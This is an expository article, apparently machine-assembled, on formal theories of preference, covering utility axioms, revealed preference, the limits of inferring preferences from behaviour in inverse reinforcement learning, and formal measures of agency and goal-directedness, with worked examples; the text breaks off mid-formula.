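# Formal theories of preference for people and for humanity as a whole

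## Preferences, utility functions, and agents that lack one

A formal theory of preference is an attempt to state exactly, in logic and mathematics, what an agent wants. Economists use such theories to model consumers, philosophers use them to explain what makes a choice rational, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to describe the goals of machines. The standard theory describes an idealised agent who can compare any two options and whose comparisons never conflict. People don't meet this ideal, and philosophers disagree about whether humanity as a whole has preferences at all. Most proposals for modelling the preferences of people and of humanity still use the vocabulary of the standard theory.

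### The preference relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent, either an individual or a collective, rates one thing against another. The basic notion is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. When both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ~ B. A preference relation consists of all such comparisons over some set of options.

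Two conditions make the relation orderly:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can rank the options from best to worst, giving better options higher numbers and tied options equal ones. These numbers form an ordinal utility function. They record only the order of the options, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two coin flips. One leads to outcomes numbered 2 or 4, which average 3, and the other to outcomes numbered 0 or 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but gives the second flip the higher average.

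### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

To compare risky options, an agent needs numbers that measure how far apart outcomes are as well as rank them. We can find these numbers using lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she becomes indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

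This procedure presupposes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and summed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when that assumption is safe. Let the options be all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Their theorem uses four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are two of them, and the others are:

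- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: for any third lottery C and any probability p above zero, A ≽ B holds exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always weakly prefers the lottery with the higher expected u.

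Both added axioms have critics. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of death is worth accepting for ten dollars. Many people deny this, although they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Many people violate independence in a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, and decision theorists still disagree about whether those people are making a mistake.

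The function u is unique only up to a positive linear transformation: if u represents the agent, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The holiday-maker's utilities could be 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1. Temperature in degrees Celsius is similar. The gap between 41 and 43 degrees equals the gap between 27 and 29, but the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, and the theorem gives no way to compare them between people. Two travellers may have the same ranking and the same indifference point at 3/4, even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Adding up different people's utilities requires a further assumption about how to match their scales.

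### Cycles and gaps

An agent can fail to meet the theorem's conditions because its preferences conflict. A stamp collector in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she considers an improvement. She brings A to a dealer, who offers her C for A and 10 cents, and she accepts. She then pays another 10 cents to swap C for B, and 10 more to swap B for A. She now has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the best-known argument for transitivity.

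The argument assumes that the collector can weigh stamps and money together, and that she would always pay something for the next swap, however much she has already paid. A collector who grows wary after one round and refuses to pay any more breaks the second assumption and loses only 30 cents. So the example shows that a cycle leaves an agent open to exploitation under certain conditions. Whether she actually loses all her money depends on the dealers she meets and how she responds.

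Comparisons can also be missing. A person may be unable to say which she would prefer, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. This may be a missing comparison rather than a tie, and a small improvement to one option can show which it is. Let P be the loss of the pyramids, Q the loss of the panda, and P+ the loss of the pyramids with one fine statue saved. She prefers P+ to P. If P and Q are tied, transitivity requires her to prefer P+ to Q as well. If she still cannot say which of P+ and Q she prefers, then P and Q are not tied and she has no comparison between them.

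The improvement has to be large enough to notice. In an old puzzle, a drinker faces a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. He is indifferent between neighbouring cups because he cannot taste the difference, yet he clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. His indifference is not transitive, so if one extra grain did not break a tie, that would not be evidence of a gap.

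An agent's preferences can have gaps for different reasons. Sometimes more knowledge or reflection would fill the gap in exactly one way. Sometimes it could be filled in several ways, and nothing about the agent determines which. And sometimes the options have such different advantages that nothing would fill it. Only in the first case can one say that the agent had a complete preference all along and had yet to discover it.

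Many philosophers represent an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions instead of one. In the pyramids case, the set could contain two functions, one giving P, P+ and Q the values 40, 41 and 60, and the other giving them 60, 61 and 40. Both rank P+ above P, so the agent prefers P+ to P. One ranks Q above both P and P+ and the other ranks it below both, so she has no preference between Q and either of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most decision theorists require only that incomplete preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. (Whether rationality requires completeness itself is disputed.) The panda-lover's preferences meet this weaker requirement, but the stamp collector's do not, because no added comparison removes her cycle.

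### People and groups as non-formal agents

The theorem applies to anything whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but the systems whose wishes matter most to us are non-formal agents. A non-formal agent is a real system, such as a person, an animal or a group, that acts on goals but was not defined by a utility function. Korinek and Balwit (2022) use a similarly broad notion in *Aligned with Whom?*, where they count an entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Their examples include a pedestrian approaching a crossing, a firm, a university and a government. They add that human behaviour may fit no utility function, since people keep track of several values at once and the balance between them shifts.

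Careful judgements can still produce cyclic preferences. A buyer might compare cars A and B by speed and prefer A, B and C by safety and prefer B, and C and A by looks and prefer C. Each judgement is reasonable on its own. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others take such cases as grounds for doubting transitivity. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with, so if the setting changes what the buyer is getting, that change belongs in the description of the option. This preserves transitivity but makes the buyer's preferences harder to record, because the same car may count as a different option in each setting.

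In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values as needed, and that these preferences change over time and conflict between contexts. If so, a record of someone's preferences depends partly on when and how they were asked.

It is also hard to say where an agent begins and ends. An addict's craving could be part of her preferences or an obstacle to them, and a man at twenty and at sixty could count as one agent who changed his mind or as two agents. The boundary is even harder to draw for humanity, whose members might include infants, the dead and people not yet born. Each choice of members could give a different result. Humanity also has gaps and conflicts both within and among its members, and it has no procedure for deciding as one that is comparable to a firm's board.

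### Two separate tasks

The problem of deriving the preference of a physical system, such as a brain and its behaviour, is easily confused with the problem of combining many preferences into one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the two in the case of AI by distinguishing matching a system to one person's preferences from matching it to an aggregate of several people's. Korinek and Balwit draw a related distinction between the goals of a system's operator and the goals of the society it affects.

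Learning what each person prefers doesn't solve the problem of combining those preferences, or vice versa. Even flawless utility functions for every person alive would not provide a common scale for adding them, and even a perfectly fair voting rule is useless without knowing what each voter prefers. Some proposals require both steps, including coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected longer.

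Both tasks can arise for a single person or for a group, however. A person choosing a design for a house may rank the plans one way by cost, another by fire safety and a third by beauty, and she has to combine these rankings much as a committee would combine those of its members. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* reports a 1986 result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause that no rule for combining such partial rankings meets four plausible conditions and also yields a complete and transitive overall ranking. A person can therefore be consistent on every aspect but inconsistent overall. A theorist who regards a group as one physical system can also try the first task on it without asking the members what they want.

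### Five tests for a theory

We can compare theories of preference by which systems they cover, what preferences rank in each theory, how they distinguish errors from preferences, whether they yield a single answer, and whether they avoid attributing preferences to every object.

Which agents a theory of preference covers depends mostly on the evidence it needs. A theory that relies on spoken judgements covers adults but not infants or dogs. One that relies on choices covers anything that chooses, but humanity as a whole seldom chooses from a set of options. A theory that covers individuals well may not apply to groups, which limits its use but does not prove it false.

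An agent may rank outcomes, histories or strategies. An outcome is a state of the world that results from action, a history is the whole course of events, and a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent could meet. In the stamp shop, if the collector ranks outcomes, a full round of trades costs her 30 cents and gains her nothing. If she ranks histories, she may enjoy an afternoon of swapping stamps and think it worth the 30 cents. The ranking may also concern the world or only the agent's experience of it. The blog post *The Domain of Your Utility Function* describes an argument that it concerns only experience, because only the state of an agent's mind affects her decisions, so she can judge only between experiences that she anticipates. This argument confuses the mind that judges with the things it judges. Someone who would die to save others ranks highly an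 outcome that she will not be there to perceive.

Error is harder to account for. A man who plays chess badly may want to win but lack skill, or he may want to lose and play skilfully to that end, and his moves would be the same either way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. Even the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences can fit their behaviour as well as plausible hypotheses do, and simplicity does not rule it out. The post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further, arguing that a machine with perfect predictions of human behaviour could conclude that humans are fully rational, without being wrong. A theory that counts some actions as mistakes must therefore draw on something besides behaviour, and should make that explicit.

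A theory can allow for errors in an agent's preferences and still permit several conflicting utility functions. For example, dropping any one comparison repairs the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Dropping C ≻ A gives the ranking A, B, C; dropping A ≻ B gives B, C, A; and dropping B ≻ C gives C, A, B. All three repairs discard equally little, but each ranks a different option first. Utility functions that differ only in zero and unit count as one answer because they agree about every choice. A set of functions that disagree is acceptable where the agent's preferences have real gaps, but a theorist who claims that every person has a definite preference needs a reason for choosing one repair over the others.

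A theory can also attribute preferences to too many things. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, namely one that rates that history above all others. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that lies twitching on the ground. It perfectly maximises a utility function that returns 1 whenever it does what it in fact does. The same method would give a rock a preference for lying where it is. Korinek and Balwit exclude the rock because describing it by its goals is rarely useful. This seems right, although usefulness varies with the observer, and they accept that the boundary is fluid. A robot, for example, is an agent while it runs and a piece of metal when it is scrapped. Excluding rocks makes it harder for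 a theory to cover everything it should, since each condition that excludes them may also exclude an infant, an ant colony or humanity.

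## Preference read from choices

The most direct way to define a person's preferences is to say that she prefers what she chooses. Anyone can check what a shopper put in her basket, whereas her feelings are private and her account of them may be inaccurate. The definition also protects her from people who claim to know what she wants better than she does, because under this definition her preferences cannot contradict her choices.

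Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, extend this approach to people whose choices conflict. They hold that a person's choices should guide judgements about her welfare simply because they are her choices, whereas many economists treat choices as evidence of underlying objectives. On their view, an economist can record where a person's choices agree and leave the rest open, without having to find a hidden objective behind the conflicts. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim adds that the rival approaches, which infer well-being from behaviour or try to measure it directly, face serious conceptual difficulties.

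### Samuelson's idea and Afriat's theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Suppose a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more. She could have afforded y but chose x, so her purchase reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never also reveals a preference for y over x.

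Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2 in one week, and the prices swap the next week. A shopper with £10 a week buys 2 apples and 4 pears in the first week, and 4 apples and 2 pears in the second. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only £8, so she has revealed a preference for each basket over the other. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits her purchases.

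The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, but with three or more goods an inconsistency can run through a longer chain. In 1967 Sydney Afriat found a test for any finite record of prices and purchases. A record passes unless a chain of revealed preferences ranks some basket x at least as high as a basket y that the shopper bought when x was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem is that a record passes if and only if some utility function that increases with every good fits it, meaning that each purchase had the highest utility of all the baskets she could afford. The function must increase with every good because otherwise one that assigned every basket the same number would fit any record.

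A second shopper buys 6 apples and 2 pears in the first week, and 2 apples and 6 pears in the second. Each basket would have cost £14 in the other week, more than she could afford, so neither purchase reveals a preference between them and the record passes. If a is the number of apples and p the number of pears, one utility function that fits is the smaller of a + 2p and 2a + p. It gives both baskets 10, and no basket she could afford in either week scores higher. Adding 1 to the second expression gives another function that fits but ranks the second week's basket higher. Adding 1 to the first expression instead reverses that ranking. A record that passes Afriat's test fits some utility function, but it may fit several that give different rankings of options the shopper never had to choose between.

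### Choosers who contradict themselves

A record that fails the test fits no such function, but many of its choices may still agree with one another. Bernheim and Rangel keep the part that agrees. They separate the set of options from the ancillary condition, which is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect a judgement of the person's welfare, such as the order of a menu. In their theory, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

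Take a canteen customer whose choices depend on which dish stands at the front of the counter:

| Available | Apple in front | Cake in front |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, cake | Apple | Cake |
| Apple, cracker | Apple | Apple |
| Cake, cracker | Cake | Cake |
| All three | Apple | Cake |

If a customer never chooses a cracker when she can have an apple or cake, the apple and the cake both rank above the cracker. When both are available, she sometimes takes the apple and sometimes the cake, so those two stay unranked. A manager who wants to serve her can safely replace a cracker with either, but her choices give no reason to favour one over the other.

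Two options can be unranked without being tied. If the two dishes were tied, taping a coin she wanted to the apple would make her choose the apple every time. If she still took whichever dish was in front, her choices would show a gap in her preferences like the one between the pyramids and the panda.

The ranking never contains a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three could choose none of them, because she never chooses an option when a higher-ranked one is available. But she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A when offered pairs, and picks A when offered all three. A ranks above B and B above C, but A and C are unranked because she has chosen each of them when the other was available. The argument requires her choice from every finite set of options, and nobody has ever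 made that many choices. In practice an economist must predict most of them from a model, which takes away some of the advantage of relying on observed choices.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking that compares more pairs than theirs must contradict some choice. If another ranking puts x above y and theirs does not, then the person chose y at least once when x was available, and the other ranking implies that this choice was a mistake.

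Whether the customer's choices conflict depends on what counts as an ancillary condition. They would no longer conflict if the options were described as "cake at the front" and "cake at the back". But if every detail went into the description, each option would appear in only one situation, and her choices would offer no guidance about any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice for her. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, while the time at which she decides would change, so it is an ancillary condition. They accept that other economists may classify features differently.

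The ranking can also leave too many pairs of options unranked. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Strawberry jam and buying nothing are then unranked relative to each other, and the more often someone's choices conflict, the fewer pairs remain ranked. Bernheim and Rangel propose setting aside choices in which the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Evidence that they were not attending to the traffic justifies ignoring that choice.

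This remedy is sensible, but it requires an assumption that choices alone do not supply. A psychologist can show that a pedestrian looked left, for example, but to call the result a mistake she must also assume that he wanted to cross safely.

### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this difficulty is. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, and they use three terms:

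- A policy, π, gives the action the agent takes in every possible situation.
- A reward function, R, gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and stands for what the agent wants.
- A planner, p, is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain an agent's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching the agent for longer or in new situations.

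Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Caution doesn't help an assistant that knows only the policy, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

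Consider a woman who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Let R give 1 to taking it in the rain and to leaving it in the dry, and 0 to the other two actions. At least three pairs explain her policy:

| Planner | Reward | In the rain | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | R | Taking scores 1, leaving scores 0, so she takes it | She wants to do what she does |
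| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −R | Taking scores −1, leaving scores 0, so she takes it | She wants the opposite and always fails |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She takes it regardless | She wants nothing |

All three make the same predictions, but they imply opposite ways of helping her. The reversal also works on more realistic explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p would give for its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So if a detailed theory of a person's biases and wishes fits her behaviour, so does one with the opposite biases and wishes.

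Ordinary motives can produce a similar ambiguity, because even opposite motives can lead to the same choice. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, holding a hand that only four tens could beat. She may want to win his money and think he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he has them.

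### Why simplicity does not settle it

The anti-rational woman seems absurd, so it is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any pair of planner and reward function that explains a policy can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table add only a short instruction to pick the highest number, pick the lowest, or ignore the numbers, so they are close to the shortest explanations possible. The intended explanation and its opposite differ by only two changes of sign, so they have nearly the same length.

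"Nearly" allows for a constant that depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the intended explanation is a single character, and so the simplest, but the designer would already have to know that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the three pairs also do well on that measure.

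Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation is considerably longer than the three in the table. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. An explanation that treats this as a bias must specify how large the error is and why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the intended explanation contains a lot of information that the policy lacks.

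This part of the argument is weaker, because a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour, for instance if human brains contain something like a planner and a reward. In that case the three pairs in the table would be slightly longer than the intended pair. But the opposite of the intended pair would still be about as short, so simplicity would give no secure reason to believe that people want good things and pursue them imperfectly.

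### How much of a reward behaviour can identify

In practice, researchers assume a planner and then ask how much of the reward function they can recover. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers this question for the most common assumptions.

If an agent always acts optimally, an observer learns which actions are best but usually not how the others compare. An agent who makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If this agent takes one road 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the roads differ more in value than if the agent split the trips 60 to 40.

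For such an agent, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One shifts reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The other, potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor. Over a whole history, these additions cancel out except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Neither change affects which policies are better than others.

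Economists had already studied the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result about potentials to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021).

The guarantee holds only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. If roads close or prices change, two reward functions that agreed before may recommend different actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the observer watches the agent in several environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward will work in new environments, even though it is still not unique.

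A more serious limitation is that people are not Boltzmann-rational. If someone breaks her diet every evening, her error is systematic, and a model that treats errors as random would imply that she doesn't care about the diet. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Models also usually assume that the person's policy stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and tries to infer the reward of someone who is still learning what to do.

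*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines the comparisons that companies use to train chatbots, in which people say which of two answers is better. Xing points out that votes may split evenly even when one answer is much better, if voters rarely notice what makes it better. The standard model would treat the two answers as about equally good. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing an answer equal η + βΔ, where Δ is the true difference in quality, β is the voter's attention and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for long answers. For any proposed set of true qualities, some values of η reproduce the votes exactly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem with attention and defaults in place of the planner.

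Uneven attention can mislead even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. About 60 per cent of voters choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 88 per cent choose B over C because C's flaws are obvious beside B. Fitting a single score for each answer to these votes in the standard way ranks B above A.

Xing also tested whether a single set of scores could explain 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, against 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). The difference is small, and the votes come from many people asking different questions, so it may reflect disagreement between voters instead of uneven attention. This makes it poor evidence that any individual voter has cyclic preferences.

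Response times can provide more information from each comparison. In an experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their answers alone showed almost nothing about the size of the difference. However, the experimenter knew the correct answer in this task, and preferences have no correct answer to check against.

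### Where the missing assumptions come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour must make assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about which of their actions are mistakes. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

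A few modest assumptions may be enough to infer preferences from choices. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the anti-rational planner. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with prior probabilities for both an agent's preferences and its decision habits, then revises them together based on the agent's choices. A different guess about the habits can lead to a different estimate of the preferences. The method shows how uncertain the answer is, but the result still depends on which errors the researcher thought to include.

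A theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences without a normative assumption. Economists who define preference as choice avoid this problem by stipulating that choosing something counts in its favour. But if they exclude some choices as mistakes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the path of a car, they need a normative assumption to decide which choices count.

People often agree about each other's mistakes, even though the theorem applies to them too. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that they agree because they share assumptions by instinct. We understand other people by modelling them on ourselves, and evolution shaped our goals and our expectations of others together. The same habit led people to explain thunder as the anger of a god. "Thor is angry" is an easy thought for a human, but a full description of an angry mind would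 be far longer than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong argues that the ordinary view of someone as wanting good things and sometimes failing is likewise simple only to a creature that already has human empathy.

A commenter, Veedrac, objected that Armstrong had shown only that the numbers are arbitrary. A temperature scale can rise or fall as things get hotter, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, Veedrac said, anyone who thinks he would like a life of pure agony as much as a happy one is factually wrong. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that the preferences we ascribe through empathy and self-reflection are good enough.

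Veedrac's comparison works only in part. Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, so physicists have an independent way to tell which end of the scale is hot. No further behaviour could provide such a check for preferences, because a policy already includes everything the person would ever do. Veedrac relies on feelings instead. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not cover feelings or the brain processes that lead to a choice. The theorem refutes the claim that behaviour alone determines what someone prefers, but a person could still have definite preferences if something else about her determines them.

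## Preference as the best explanation of a physical system's behaviour

Any preference can fit a person's behaviour if we are free to choose how she acts on it, but some preferences explain her behaviour better than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of explaining a system. In the physical stance, we predict what it will do from its composition and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what serves those desires. Dennett holds that we may attribute desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take this to mean roughly that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent.

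*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground does not. The neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, consists of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, yet "it wants to win" is a short and useful description of it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats the room when the room is cold" and "it wants the room to be near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

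Formal versions of the intentional stance replace these judgements with a calculation. Most of them avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming that agents pursue their goals fairly well, so they only have to find the goal.

### Oesterheld's formula

Economic models usually start with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts with a physical world and no list of agents. His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells, each in one of finitely many states, with a rule that determines every cell's next state from the present state of the world. He defines the total satisfaction of preferences in such a world in four steps.

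1. Take any finite set of cells at time step i. The pattern of states in those cells is a structure, written str@i. Every structure counts as a possible agent, so there is no need to decide beforehand where agents begin and end.
2. Take any utility function u that assigns a number to each complete history of the world. Imagine that a roughly rational chooser picked the structure in order to maximise u. P(str@i | u) is the probability that this chooser would pick this structure from all those that could fill the same cells.
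3. Give each utility function a prior probability P(u), which is higher for functions with shorter descriptions. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that u is the structure's goal:

   P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

4. Multiply the value of the actual history h under each utility function by that function's probability, and add the results. This is the structure's welfare. The total for the world adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step:

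   Σᵢ Σ_str@i Σᵤ P(u | str@i) · u(h)

The second step explains why a stone doesn't want entropy to increase. Entropy increases no matter what occupies the stone's place, so a chooser who wanted that increase would have no special reason to pick a stone.

A small example shows how the formula works. Suppose a world has a sky cell that alternates between light and dark, a lamp cell, and two control cells that never change. The first control cell determines whether the lamp is on when the sky is dark, and the second whether it is on when the sky is light. The actual setting turns the lamp on in the dark and off in the light. Consider only four utility functions, with scores from 0 to 1:

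- "Indifferent" gives every history 0.
- "Lamp on" gives the share of time that the lamp is on.
- "Steady light" gives the share of time that exactly one of the sky and the lamp is light.
- "Made to measure" gives 1 if the control cells have exactly their actual setting, and 0 otherwise.

The imagined chooser picks each of the four possible settings with probability proportional to 16ᵘ, where u is the setting's score, so a setting with a score of 1 is sixteen times as likely as one with a score of 0.

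| Utility function | Prior | Score of the actual setting | Probability of choosing it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| Lamp on | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.137 |
| Steady light | 0.25 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.457 |
| Made to measure | 0.05 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.120 |

The most probable goal is steady light, and the controller's welfare is about 0.65. The made-to-measure function predicts the setting even better, but it is less probable because its prior is low. If we swap the priors of the last two functions, the probability of made to measure rises to 0.54 and that of steady light falls to 0.08. Oesterheld answers the objection that everything maximises some utility function by allowing made-to-measure functions but giving them low priors. The result therefore depends on the language in which we measure the length of a description.

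The formula has more trouble with things that do nothing. Suppose we add a cell that never changes and affects nothing. Under all four utility functions, either state of the cell is equally good, so its state is no evidence about its goal and the posterior equals the prior. The cell is then 60 per cent likely to care about the lamp or its controls, and its welfare is 0.45. This conflicts with Oesterheld's expectation that meaningless structures will get a high probability only for constant utility functions, which make no difference to any decision. Ten such cells form 1,023 different structures, and each adds 0.45 to the total at every time step, so together they far outweigh the controller. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents might dominate the sum, and that the formula is too hard to compute for anyone to check easily.

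We also need a theory of rational choice to say what a rational chooser would pick, and philosophers disagree about which theory is correct. Oesterheld leaves open how to put different agents' utilities on a common scale, so doubling one agent's utility function would double that agent's influence on the total. Humanity is also a structure, so the total would include a term for humanity as well as one for each person.

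### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues ask whether a system has a goal at all. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about something that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device responds to each situation according to a fixed table of reactions. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, but makes a mistake with some probability ε. Each kind includes many specific hypotheses, and Orseau and colleagues average the probability that these give to the observed behaviour. If M_d is the average for devices and M_g the average for agents, and both kinds are equally likely at first, then:

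P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The test of the method used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of each average, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
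|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The fourth path shows that an inefficient system can still count as an agent, because few simple reactions would have brought the triangle to that balloon. The random path fits neither hypothesis well, but the method has to divide all the probability between them.

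In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents could have only one goal, the device explanation was much better, at 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent explanation. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3, making the agent explanation the better one. People change their minds often, so an observer who assumes fixed goals could mistake a person for a device.

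The answer also depends heavily on the observer's choice of prior. In the general version, the hypotheses include every computable device, and shorter programs are more probable. But one short program can take any goal and work out the best actions, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a small, fixed amount of program length. This makes the comparison much less informative. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a prior that also penalises programs for running time. That prior does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, however, so everything may start to look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest penalising goals twice as heavily for length.

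### Measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how strongly a system pursues a goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

For a utility function U, they consider the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. For a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies described earlier, one for each value of β. MEG uses the β that gives the best predictions:

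MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

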